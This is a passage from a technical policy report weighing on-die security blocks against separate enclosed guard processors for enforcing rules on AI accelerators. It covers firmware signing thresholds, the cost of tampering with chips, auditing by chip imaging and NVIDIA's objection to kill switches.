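| Dedicated block on the die | Whatever the designer connects to it | Link traffic or an essential function | External links and the connection to memory |
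| Chiplet | Traffic that passes through it | That traffic | The link between the dies, and external links |
| Memory stack | Data stored in that stack | Access to that data | The connection to the accelerator, and external links |

### Many small blocks or one enclosed guard

Ansari's taxonomy contrasts the embedded off-switch with flexHEG's single guard in an enclosure. The off-switch is made of blocks distributed across the die, which provides redundancy but leaves them with no tamper-proof boundary. A single guard is easier to protect because the designer can concentrate the defences in one place, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published a figure for how much performance the accelerator loses if all its traffic goes through the guard.

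Ansari recommends existing performance counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud companies are cooperative, and enclosed guards for international verification. Ansari leaves distributed blocks out of this recommendation, partly because of doubts about their size. A budget of 40,000 transistors looks tight once a designer adds detectors for voltage glitches and protection against side channels, which leak secret information through things like timing or power consumption. Chips in smartcards and payment terminals devote a good deal of area to such defences.

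The objection is reasonable, since the signature circuit alone takes up 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors. But it is weaker for the main off-switch design, because a block that only checks signatures has no secret to leak. Side-channel protection matters for the variants that store secret keys. The blocks could also be larger. At 160,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 2% of an H100's transistors, and a designer could use fewer blocks.

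The two designs also do different jobs, so choosing between them may be unnecessary. The enclosed guard can analyse a workload, which a security block can't, but the blocks are much harder to remove from the accelerator. An accelerator could have off-switches that accept licences only from an external guard. The guard could then stop the accelerator without controlling its wires, though it would still need a trustworthy way to see what the accelerator was doing. If an attacker broke the enclosure and cut the guard out, the chip would stop once the allowance from its last licence ran out.

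### How much it costs to alter a die

All these designs depend on a die being difficult to alter. Chip companies already correct prototypes with machines that can alter a die. The disagreement is about whether an attacker could afford to use these machines on thousands of chips.

Petrie argues that the features on advanced chips are too small for most such machines to resolve, and that an off-switch would require thousands of precise changes to every chip. Ansari accepts that a state's laboratories could alter individual chips but considers it economically implausible that they would alter thousands. Some people in online discussions of flexHEG add that the relevant circuits lie beneath many layers of wiring and that the altered chips would have to run for weeks in a data centre without further attention.

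A commenter on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h, estimated that modifying a chip would probably cost under $1,000, based on renting a machine for $100 to $350 an hour and needing less than an hour for each change. The commenter added that more expensive machines can work at a finer scale. The commenter works at TamperSec, which develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The estimate also allows about a day to prepare each chip, based on work on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, which is far simpler than an H100.

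Both sides could be right, because they have different numbers of changes per chip in mind. At $1,000 a chip, defeating a single gate on 10,000 chips would cost $10 million. That is a small fraction of the price of the chips, and 1% of the budget of the secret $1 billion project that Petrie treats as the main threat. If the attacker had to make 10,000 changes to each chip, at an hour each, machine rental alone would cost between $1 million and $3.5 million per chip, and each chip would occupy a machine for more than a year. At six minutes per change, each chip would still take about six weeks.

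A single block on the die is therefore not necessarily safe from a well-funded attacker, but altering thousands of blocks one by one looks unaffordable even on the sceptic's figures. That expense is a barrier only if there is no shortcut. Rohlf expects a state that can buy plenty of chips to overcome most physical defences, and it could practise on some of those chips until it found a method that avoided changing every block separately. An attacker could also exploit a weakness elsewhere. jonathan h regards altering the die as the most advanced attack and expects easier ones to exist, against stored keys or against the separate device that checks an H100's firmware.

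A state might also interfere with the chips' design or manufacture. Ansari considers this the more serious threat, because one hidden change would affect a whole production run at almost no extra cost per chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection against attacks on chip manufacturing, and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. For the off-switch, Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

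## Whether updatable rules need a separate processor

Under premise 5 of the redundancy argument, the separate guard's remaining advantages are that its rules can change and that outsiders can audit it. The ability to change rules is a fairly weak reason for a second chip, because any processor that accepts signed firmware can take new rules, whether it is on the accelerator's die or beside it.

"Updating" can mean several things. An authority might lower a cap on training from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which changes one number. It might add a rule about reinforcement learning, which needs new software. It might replace a signature algorithm that quantum computers have made unsafe, or replace the guard itself because its circuits have a flaw.

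| What changes | Processor on the accelerator's die | Separate guard |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter, such as a cap | Yes | Yes |
| The rule software | Yes, within its speed and memory | Yes, within its speed and memory |
| Cryptographic algorithms | Mostly, but not the first check at start-up | The same, unless someone replaces the part |
| The physical part | Only along with the accelerator | Yes, if the enclosure allows it |

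Parameters are the safest thing to change, because a designer can limit their range. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a scheme in which a signed licence gives a chip a budget and an expiry date, while a layer on the accelerator enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed. Petrie and Aarne would let a small majority change a parameter within a set range, but would require a supermajority to replace the whole system.

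### How the guard accepts an update

FlexHEG extends ordinary firmware signing to several signers. Suppose a guard stores the public keys of five parties, A to E, and needs three of them to approve an update. New firmware arrives with six signatures attached. The guard computes a hash of the firmware and checks the signatures against it one by one:

1. A's signature is valid, so the count is 1.
2. There is another signature from A. The guard skips it, because A has already counted.
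3. F has signed, but F isn't on the list, so the guard skips this one too.
4. B's signature belongs to a different version of the firmware, so it fails the check.
5. C's signature is valid, and the count is 2.
6. D's signature is valid, and the count is 3. The guard accepts the update without needing E.

Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for this takes about two dozen lines. It covers only the approval, so the guard also needs rollback protection.

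If updates need signatures from k = 3 of n = 5 parties, a thief needs three keys to forge an update, and the system still works if two parties lose theirs. Blocking an update also takes three parties, or n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but if only two parties refused, the other three could still approve the update. They expect major states to insist on a veto, so their basic design requires every approver to sign, which lets the most risk-tolerant party limit how strict the rules can be.

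Updates can also change who approves later updates. Three of the five parties could sign an update that removes the other two or lowers the threshold to one signature. Requiring all five signatures for such changes isn't enough, because the code that counts signatures is part of the firmware. Three parties could approve an ordinary update with a different counting rule hidden in it. The five-signature requirement therefore has to cover any update that could touch the counting code, or that code has to be somewhere ordinary updates can't reach.

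### Making the owner install it

An owner who dislikes a new rule can choose not to install it, whether the guard is on the AI chip's die or on a separate processor. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, states that an attacker with physical access can easily defeat any update mechanism, wherever it is.

FlexHEG blocks the accelerator if the owner doesn't keep the guard's firmware up to date. The guard needs a new licence at regular intervals, and each licence states a minimum firmware version. Suppose the guards are running version 7, and on 1 March an owner obtains a three-month licence that accepts version 7 or later. On 2 March, three of the five parties sign version 8, which lowers the training cap. The owner can ignore version 8 until 1 June. After that, the only licences available require version 8, and a guard still running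 version 7 blocks the accelerator.

The owner has therefore delayed the rule by almost three months, which is longer than the 56 days DeepSeek needed to train V3. Owners who see a rule coming could renew all their licences just before it takes effect. If renewals were spread evenly instead, the average delay would be about six weeks. Shorter licences reduce the delay but are more work for operators, especially in data centres with no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, devices that let licences in but no data out.

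The three-month limit also holds only if the guard has a reliable clock. If the guard instead counts the accelerator's clock cycles, an owner can leave chips idle and use the saved allowance later under the old rule. Petrie and Aarne would require usage reports to prevent this. A separate guard has a small practical advantage because, in the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, the battery for its tamper sensors can also keep a clock running. A processor on the die would need a battery somewhere else.

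In a variant by Aarne and Petrie, each update has an expiry date. Early versions might last only a month, so the parties can fix bugs quickly. When a version expires, the guard locks the accelerator or falls back to a baseline ruleset. If negotiations over the next version fail, a smaller group of approvers can extend the current one, which stops any single party from shutting down everyone's chips.

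After all the parties agree to a stricter version, one of them could secretly extend the old version for use in its own data centres. A guard running the old version cannot detect that a newer one exists. Attestation would show which chips are out of date, but an owner could claim that those chips were lost in transit.

How easy this is depends on the thresholds. If an update needs three of five signatures and an extension needs two, A, B and C can approve the new rule while D and E extend the old one, without anyone signing both. If an extension also needs three, the two groups must share at least one member, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. In general, with n possible signers, an update with k signatures and an extension with m share at least k + m − n signers. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's signing key in its own guard processor, which would number everything it signs and would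 not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

None of this needs much hardware. The processor must compute a hash, check a few signatures, measure time and store a version number. Caliptra, which is designed to be built into the chip it protects, sets aside 128 fuse bits for the version number. If each forced update used one bit, monthly updates could continue for more than ten years.

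### New algorithms and new parts

Changing cryptographic algorithms is harder because the first check at start-up runs from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The check can't rely on unverified firmware.

The ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation shows how much flexibility is still possible. Each signer provides two signatures, one made with a conventional elliptic-curve algorithm and one with an algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers, so a forger would have to break both. Fuses select whether the chip uses LMS or ML-DSA as the quantum-resistant algorithm. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, from another open-source root-of-trust project, also describes combining a conventional algorithm with a quantum-resistant one.

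These chips can switch among the algorithms their designers included, but new ones can't be added to their ROM. The Caliptra roadmap from CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists ML-DSA as starting with hardware version 2.0. Microsoft says version 2.1 also offers ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to agree on keys.

Later firmware can add other algorithms in software, for example to set up keys for the links. But the ROM still uses the old algorithms to check that firmware. If an attacker breaks both of the old algorithms, they can forge firmware that leaves out the new protection.

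A separate guard has the same problem, because it also has to start from something fixed. Using an FPGA for some or all of the rule logic, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would let the guard's owners change the circuits as well as the software. But something permanent would still have to check the configuration that the FPGA loads, so only a new part would solve the problem completely.

Some server parts are designed to be replaced. The Datacenter Secure Control Module is a standard plug-in card for server management, so an operator who needs new security hardware can replace the card and keep the motherboard. NVIDIA's NVL72 uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections. Amazon has also put its own NICs into NVL72 systems. The management card is the easiest part to replace, but it is poorly placed to block anything because it isn't on the main data path.

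Replacing the guard also conflicts with the goal of never opening the enclosure. If a sealed enclosure holds one accelerator and one guard, replacing the guard means discarding the accelerator too, as it would if the guard were on the die. A rack-sized enclosure that inspectors open under supervision would avoid this waste, but an owner could use maintenance as cover for tampering.

Pairing limits the benefit further. If the accelerator encrypts its link to the guard, a replacement guard has to use algorithms the accelerator already supports. Replacing the guard can fix a flaw at the guard's end of the link but not at the accelerator's. A new guard can use a completely new set of algorithms only in arrangement A, where the accelerator does no encryption.

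The best argument for a removable processor is probably that updated rules may need more computing power than the original has. Petrie and Aarne consider running a large language model locally to look for disguised violations in the workload logs, and replacing it as better models appear. A small processor chosen years earlier couldn't run one. But the model doesn't have to run on the guard. Petrie and Aarne suggest running it on either the hardware being monitored or additional secure hardware. An operator could replace that hardware as often as necessary, while a guard on the die kept collecting the logs and controlling the links.

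### Rules fixed in silicon

Embedded off-switches have hardwired keys and no firmware to update, so nobody can weaken the check by signing a new version.

This protects the chip's licence check but not the key used to sign licences. A chip owner working with someone who stole that key would benefit about as much as from removing the off-switch.

Updatable guards and hardwired keys differ in what happens after a key is stolen. If a thief steals one of five keys for an updatable guard, the other parties can sign an update that replaces it. A thief who steals three can rewrite the list of signers and lock out the rightful ones. A thief who steals a hardwired key can't lock anyone out, but the authorities can't revoke the key, so every chip that accepts it is vulnerable for the rest of its life. Hardwiring also makes any flaw in the checking circuit permanent.

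The precautions Petrie suggests, such as separate keys for each batch of chips, therefore have to be in place before the chips are made.

A governance gate could copy Caliptra's compromise, in which the manufacturer commits at the factory to a list of up to four elliptic-curve keys and either four ML-DSA or 32 LMS keys. Blowing a fuse permanently disables one of them. The chip can then tolerate the theft of a few keys without ever accepting one that wasn't on the original list. Access to the fuses would have to be strictly controlled, since anyone who could disable every key could leave the chip unable to start.

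Updatable systems have the same problem if owners are guaranteed the right to fall back to a baseline ruleset. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody can patch a security flaw in that baseline without the owner's cooperation, because the guard must always accept that version.

Whether to fix a function in silicon should probably depend on how likely it is to change. Caps and lists of approved partners will change often. The requirement to reject data without a valid tag is unlikely to change with policy, so plaintext refusal is a fairly good candidate for permanent circuits. A stronger reason to put it there is that whoever signs the accelerator's firmware could remove the check if it were in firmware.

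### Who signs the accelerator's firmware

The three-of-five rule applies only to the guard. The accelerator has its own firmware, and an H100 accepts any version NVIDIA has signed, subject to rollback protection.

Suppose the guard and the accelerator are paired, and the accelerator's firmware contains the rule against plaintext. If NVIDIA signs a new version without that rule, the accelerator accepts it because the signature is valid and the version number is higher than the last. The owner can then disconnect the guard, even though it still follows its own rules, and wire the accelerators to one another. None of these steps requires approval from any of the five parties.

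Either three of the five parties or NVIDIA alone can therefore control the accelerator. Arrangement C has a similar weakness, since new firmware could let the accelerator accept its link keys from the owner. NVIDIA's signature makes little difference in arrangement A, because the accelerator does not block anything there.

Even if NVIDIA didn't want to sign such a version, a government could order it to, or a thief could steal the key. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement in the car industry, where a root key controlled by the manufacturer authorises the keys used to sign firmware. The paper warns that a compromise at this level can put malicious but validly signed firmware on large numbers of vehicles.

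Attestation would reveal the unfamiliar firmware to a verifier, but outsiders can't easily rule out beforehand that a permissive version exists. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature is enough to prove an update was signed, but proving that one was not signed would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

*Resourced Authority* calls the key that signs licences "the locus of governance authority" and says a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow service could hold it. But if firmware enforces the licences, the key that signs the firmware is more powerful, because whoever holds it can remove the need for a licence.

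One solution is to refuse plaintext in circuits that the firmware can't configure. This would take some care on a GPU with management processors that can reach almost everything on the die, and any mistake would be permanent. The alternative is to require more than one signature on the accelerator's firmware.

### Firmware with more than one signer

Caliptra already does something like this with a two-of-two rule, under which a chip's vendor and its owner must both sign the Caliptra firmware. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established the project in 2022, and it is intended for chips that include GPUs.

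The second signer, the owner, is the party that a guard is supposed to restrain. The owner's signature stops the vendor from imposing firmware on an unwilling customer, but it gives no protection when the vendor offers permissive firmware and the customer accepts it.

The requirement also depends on whether the chip's fuses record the owner's key. If they do, Caliptra refuses any firmware without a matching signature. If they don't, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file and includes it in its attestation. A verifier can then see which key was used, but the chip will start whichever owner key was used.

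A governance scheme could adapt this by recording a regulator's key in the owner's fuses at the factory. The vendor could then no longer remove plaintext refusal by itself. Several other things would have to be right:

- **The second signature must cover the right firmware.** In Caliptra's passive mode, it checks only its own firmware and records measurements of the rest. In subsystem mode, it also authorises the chip's other firmware, using a signed list. The regulator would have to sign that list as well.
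- **Nobody may change the second signer.** Version 2.1 supports transfers of ownership, so a governance version would need to restrict them.
- **Rollback protection must stay on.** Caliptra has a fuse that disables it.

Three-of-five approval would also have to happen before the signature reaches the chip. The owner's slot can hold a list of keys, but the list is for changing keys, and Caliptra doesn't require signatures from several keys at once. The five parties could keep one key in a hardware security module that signs only when three of them agree, but they would then all have to trust that module. Cloud companies would also lose some control, because the slot exists so that they can approve the firmware on their own machines.

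OpenTitan divides authority differently. In an older copy of its secure-boot specification, published by Open Se Cura, the chip's creator signs an early stage of the start-up software and the owner signs a later one. Whichever party controls the stage containing the rule that refuses plaintext could remove that rule without the other's approval.

These designs show that checking two signatures at start-up is ordinary engineering. Approval by several governments is much less developed. Ansari found no prototype of it for operating licences, and lists as open questions how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond and who chooses the signatories. It is also unclear how soon AI accelerators will use Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists AMD and NVIDIA among the organisations speaking in sessions on Caliptra and related projects at an industry summit in October, but that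 is weak evidence of what their accelerators run.

If manufacturers adopted shared signing, the case against a separate guard would be stronger. Five parties who must approve the accelerator's firmware could also approve rules written into it, so the guard's own update process would add little. If the manufacturer remains the only signer, it can undo the guard's protection however strict the guard's update process is, unless plaintext refusal is fixed in hardware or the enclosure is not breached.

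A separate guard would still be easier to administer. Manufacturers change accelerator firmware to fix bugs and improve performance. Five governments probably won't want to review every release, and NVIDIA probably won't want to show them the code. An urgent security fix could also be delayed while it waits for a third signature. The guard's firmware is smaller and can be updated on a separate schedule. A dedicated block on the accelerator's die could also have its own firmware and signers, as long as the manufacturer's firmware can't rewrite the block or send data around it.

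## Whether a separate processor is easier to audit

The other advantage that premise 5 leaves to a separate guard is that outsiders can audit it. An audit has to assure owners that the guard can't spy on them or shut down their chips on somebody's secret order. It also has to assure everyone else that nobody has built in a flaw that lets an owner escape the rules. A country in a treaty would need both assurances, because it would own guarded chips and also depend on the guards in its rivals' data centres.

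### The case for a separate chip

In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip partly because outsiders can see little of how a closed-source accelerator is designed or made. Petrie and Aarne add that a guard can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that speed matters less for a guard. The guard's designers could publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. One audited design could serve several types of accelerator, and a different company could make it, which would help a government that distrusts the accelerator's manufacturer.

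Both reports propose the same checks. The most direct is to publish the guard's design and compare it with physical scans of finished chips picked at random.

Another option is to run some or all of the guard's logic on an FPGA. Anyone can inspect a published configuration, and the repetitive structure of an FPGA may make physical irregularities easier to spot. The operator can also load different configurations that do the same job, so an alteration to the chip that targets one configuration would probably not affect the others.

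A device could also contain guards from three manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and act only when at least two agree. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of corrupting each manufacturer, independently of the others. The chance of corrupting at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

Voting protects the guard's decisions better than its secrets. All three processors see the same data, so a single corrupted one could still leak it if it had a way to send a signal out. Someone also has to audit the circuit that counts the votes. Petrie and Aarne warn that using more manufacturers may make it easier for one corrupted guard to sabotage the accelerator.

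FPGAs have their own problem, because manufacturers mostly keep the format of the configuration file secret. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found no peer-reviewed public tool that can turn an arbitrary configuration file back into a circuit. Some researchers claimed to have decoded the format completely but had tested this only on tiny circuits, in one case a 3-bit adder. An auditor could instead rebuild the file from the published source and check that the two files match, but would usually have to trust the FPGA maker's software to do so.

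### What the auditor has to inspect

The length of the audit depends on what keeps the guard in the path.

| Design | Outside the accelerator | Inside the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A: only the guards encrypt | The guard, and the enclosure with its sensors, self-destruct mechanism and cable exits | Nothing, unless the self-destruct mechanism uses the die |
| B: the accelerator also encrypts to its guard | The guard | Key storage, pairing, refusal logic, start-up checks, and every other port and debugging interface |
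| C: the accelerators encrypt to one another | A simpler guard that handles keys and approvals | Everything in B, plus expiry limits and a key input that only the guard can use |
| Guard block on the die | Nothing | The block, its connections to the ports, start-up checks, and anything that could bypass or rewrite it |

In arrangements B and C, moving the guard off the die removes little from the accelerator besides the rule engine. The auditor still has to inspect the accelerator's keys and refusal logic, as well as a second device with its own keys and start-up checks. This is at least as much to inspect as with a guard on the die, and may be slightly more. However, the auditor can recheck the rule engine, which is likely to change most often, without the accelerator manufacturer's help.

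Arrangement A can spare the auditor from inspecting the inside of the accelerator, depending on the self-destruct mechanism. Fuses spread across the accelerator's die would still need inspecting. Petrie and colleagues preferred mechanisms that leave the die unchanged, such as a reactive material added during packaging, but they did so because designers could add them later, not to make auditing easier.

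However, the enclosure may be just as hard to audit. Petrie and Aarne note that the companies selling the top-rated enclosures publish little about how they resist tampering, because hardware security often relies on keeping such details secret. People who depend on an enclosure can't examine it properly if its design has to stay secret. Petrie and Aarne also worry that a state involved in designing the enclosure could make it vulnerable to a particular laser attack, a weakness they think would be very hard to rule out.

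### Open blocks in closed chips

Most arguments for a separate processor are arguments for a small, open design, which could also go inside a proprietary chip. The open-source roots of trust OpenTitan and Caliptra show that this is realistic. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for guards on the die, with the manufacturer publishing the design of the guard block and keeping the rest of the chip private. They estimate that designing an open guard block would take 10 to 40 person-years. The block could then be reused in a NIC, another part of the accelerator or a chiplet, so reuse doesn't require a separate chip either.

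Published source code doesn't prove what a factory made. Design software turns the code into a list of logic cells, which are small standard circuits, and arranges them in a layout. The foundry makes masks from the layout, then uses them to make the chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) points out that one person with access to the layout files could swap a few cells, and normal production would carry the change into every chip.

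The source code also doesn't show how the manufacturer connected the block. Suppose an accelerator contains an exact copy of OpenTitan, whose output is supposed to switch on the NVLink ports. If the manufacturer wires the ports to be always on, OpenTitan will still start up correctly, check signatures and refuse bad licences, but the ports will work anyway. An auditor needs the design of the surrounding circuits to find this, and the manufacturer wants to keep that design private.

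A separate guard's own connections are easier to check because they run across a circuit board. Those are the connections that matter in arrangement A. In B and C, however, the accelerator's refusal logic has to control its ports through wiring inside the die, so the auditor has the same problem as with OpenTitan.

### What chip imaging can find

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether microscope images can reveal altered cells. The four chips tested were made with processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features). One team created ten mismatches between each chip and its design file, six with replaced cells and four with cells added where the design had only filler. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope and compared them with the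 file.

| Process | Cells | Area | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The false alarms are a smaller problem, since a person can check 360 suspicious cells much more easily than 1.5 million.

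Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes one of the researchers as saying that machine learning could probably find the missed changes. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images with a simpler method, comparing the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. They combined 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise. Their method found every planted change and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

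They also found that some cells with different functions have identical patterns of vias, so sharper images of the same kind won't help distinguish them. In most pairs, one cell is the logical opposite of the other. The 28 nm cell library had five of these pairs, and the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries had one each. Dorschel and colleagues designed altered versions of Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping a few lookalike cells was enough to disable the core's privilege checks, which stop ordinary programs from reading protected memory. They didn't manufacture the altered chips.

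The designer can fix this by leaving out the lookalike cells. In the 28 nm version of the core, this increased area by only 0.013% and power consumption by only 0.022%. An attacker could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

This fix only deals with swapped cells. A malicious foundry could make subtler changes that wouldn't show up in ordinary images, such as changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon. The images also don't show the layers of wiring above the cells, so they wouldn't reveal a port that is always on. To check the wiring, an auditor has to remove and photograph the layers one at a time, and Karadağ and colleagues say perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

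Better layouts don't remove the need for inspection either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at the 7 nm node in which 23 chip designers tried to create layouts that attackers couldn't insert malicious circuits into. Even the best layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Why a small chip on an older process helps

Accelerators are made with much newer processes than the chips in these imaging studies. The H100, for example, uses a 4 nm process. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on imaging chips with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors used at 22 nm and below, and none on chips with gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers introduced around 2022. Government laboratories may be able to do more than academics, because the equipment can cost millions of dollars and much of the practical work is for national security. That could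 be enough for a treaty between major powers, but smaller countries would have to trust the major powers' findings.

The AI chip's size is the other difficulty. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an 820 mm² die, roughly the size of an H100. Finer features would probably make imaging slower. A guard the size of the 28 nm test chip would take a day and a half.

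Easier auditing is probably the best argument for a separate guard. A separate guard can use an older manufacturing process that auditors know how to inspect, while a block on the accelerator's die has to use the accelerator's process. An auditor could save time by imaging only that block, but would still have to trace its connections through the rest of the chip.

How much this helps depends on the guard's job. In arrangement C, the guard only handles keys and approvals, so a chip made on an old process may be fast enough. In A and B, it has to keep up with the links. A guard that also rechecks the accelerator's calculations needs more computing power than a small 90 nm chip could easily provide. Guards that do less are therefore easier to inspect.

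### Checking chips without destroying them all

Removing the silicon destroys the chip, so auditors can inspect only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says destructive imaging would need a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the auditor picks some chips to destroy and the customer uses the rest. The manufacturer must not know which chips the auditor will pick.

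If every chip comes from the same altered mask, an auditor needs to destroy and inspect only one to find the alteration. But *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes an attacker who uses a separate mask for a small share of the chips, so destroying a few doesn't show that the rest are unaltered. If 4,000 guards in a batch of 100,000 are altered, an auditor who destroys 100 at random has a 98% chance of picking at least one altered guard. If only ten are altered, the chance is about 1%.

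Sampling is therefore fairly good at catching an owner who needs thousands of unguarded accelerators for a training run, but poor at catching a spy who needs a backdoor in only a few. It is also practical only for small chips. If each guard took 36 hours to image, one microscope could image 100 in 150 days, but 100 dies the size of an H100 would take it 350 years.

X-ray imaging could avoid this destruction. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland mapped the inside of a commercial chip from the 7 nm node at a resolution of 4 nm. That chip is much closer to a modern AI accelerator than anything in the microscope studies. Collecting the data took 40 hours at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. An upgrade to the synchrotron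 could in theory reduce this to an hour.

Laboratory equipment is much slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip, a cube about 11 micrometres on each side, in just over 10 hours, and estimates that two hours would have been enough. Imaging one square millimetre to that depth would take almost 9,000 such cubes, or about two years at two hours each. For now, X-rays are more useful for examining a suspicious spot than for checking a whole guard processor.

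### NVIDIA's objection to built-in controls

Most of these designs would need the cooperation of an accelerator manufacturer, and the largest, NVIDIA, opposes built-in controls on principle. In its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues that a hardware kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

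NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that let the authorities recover users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. NVIDIA does not object to optional software that customers control, such as performance monitoring tools.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a US bill that would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips. The advocacy group says software could estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles by timing a signal. The chip's owner would control the software, which couldn't read the chip's data or switch the chip off. The group argues that this isn't a backdoor by NVIDIA's own definition. It also distinguishes the bill from the Clipper Chip, which used secret algorithms and needed new hardware.

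Industry associations call the technology untested and say it can't work in data centres without an internet connection. The group replies that prototypes already run on H100s, and that the bill lets such data centres use on-site audits instead.

This is a reasonable defence of location checks, but it doesn't apply to a guard that enforces rules. CAIS Action Fund says the bill can't be read as requiring anything that might hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. An enforcing guard is meant to stop the accelerator in some circumstances, so both sides of this debate reject that kind of control, or at least don't defend it.

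Making the guard a separate part partly answers NVIDIA's objection. In arrangement A, NVIDIA could sell everyone the same unmodified GPU, and only customers who had agreed to the rules would have a guard fitted. If the guard only verifies past work and the owner decides what to report, it is close to the optional tools NVIDIA accepts. In arrangements B and C, the GPU does not work without an approved partner. NVIDIA would presumably call that a kill switch wherever the guard was, unless customers could choose a GPU without the feature.

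The worry about secret access is more about whether the guard's design is open than about where the guard is. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guard never contact anyone without the owner's permission, and that owners be able to compile its firmware from public source code. The Clipper Chip's secret design is an argument for doing this. An openly designed guard built into the AI chip could follow the same rules, but its owner would find it harder to check that the manufacturer had built and connected it according to the published design.

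The risk of a single point of failure is harder to address. Requiring several parties to sign an update means that one stolen key isn't enough to shut down every chip. But a flaw shared by all the guards could still do it, and so could an attacker who triggered the tamper response in many enclosures at once. Petrie and colleagues list preventing such attacks as a design requirement, but leave the sensors needed to meet it to future work. A separate chip has this risk just as a built-in one does, and the self-destruct mechanism makes it worse because a false alarm would permanently destroy the accelerator.

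## What a separate processor can observe, and how the two designs fail

A separate guard may add more than updatable rules and separate auditing, which are its only benefits under premise 5. It might also observe the accelerator without relying on what the accelerator reports about itself, and it might keep working after the accelerator's own controls have failed.

### What the guard can read

In arrangement A, where only the guards encrypt, a guard on the accelerator's only data path can read everything that goes in or out, including the programs the host sends. In arrangement B, the accelerator encrypts its link to the guard, but the guard has the key, so it can read just as much. Petrie and colleagues would also give the guard access to some of the chip's internal state.

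In arrangement C, the accelerators encrypt their traffic directly to one another. The guard may receive only ciphertext, or nothing if nobody sends it a copy. It still has a list of which accelerators communicate with each other, because it releases the keys. Petrie and Aarne point out that controlling the key exchange lets the guard see clearly how the cluster is set up.

| Can the guard see... | A and B | C |
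|---|---|---|
| which accelerators may communicate? | Yes | Yes |
| how much data they exchange? | Yes | Only with a tap on the link or a count from the accelerator |
| what the data contains? | Yes | Only with a tap and the keys |
| programs and data from the host? | Yes | Only if the host link goes through the guard |
| results that stay in the accelerator's memory? | Only if it can read the memory directly | Only if it can read the memory directly |
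| how many operations the accelerator performs? | Only by estimating, or from the accelerator's counters | Only by estimating, or from the accelerator's counters |

The list of connections is enough for some rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using encrypted connections to verify which accelerators are working together and, if regulations authorise it, to limit how many can do so.

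The list reveals much less about what the cluster is doing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), even the pattern of traffic within a server may not distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), because both spread work across neighbouring chips. Counting accelerators is also unlikely to expose a state breaking a treaty, because the state can split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless.

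In arrangement C, the guard already has the keys, so a tap on the cable could give it the contents as well. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe taps that record a random sample of the traffic. Sampling is necessary because recording everything on a 100 GB/s link would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. They warn that sharing keys with a tap could weaken security. A tap that only copies traffic also can't block it.

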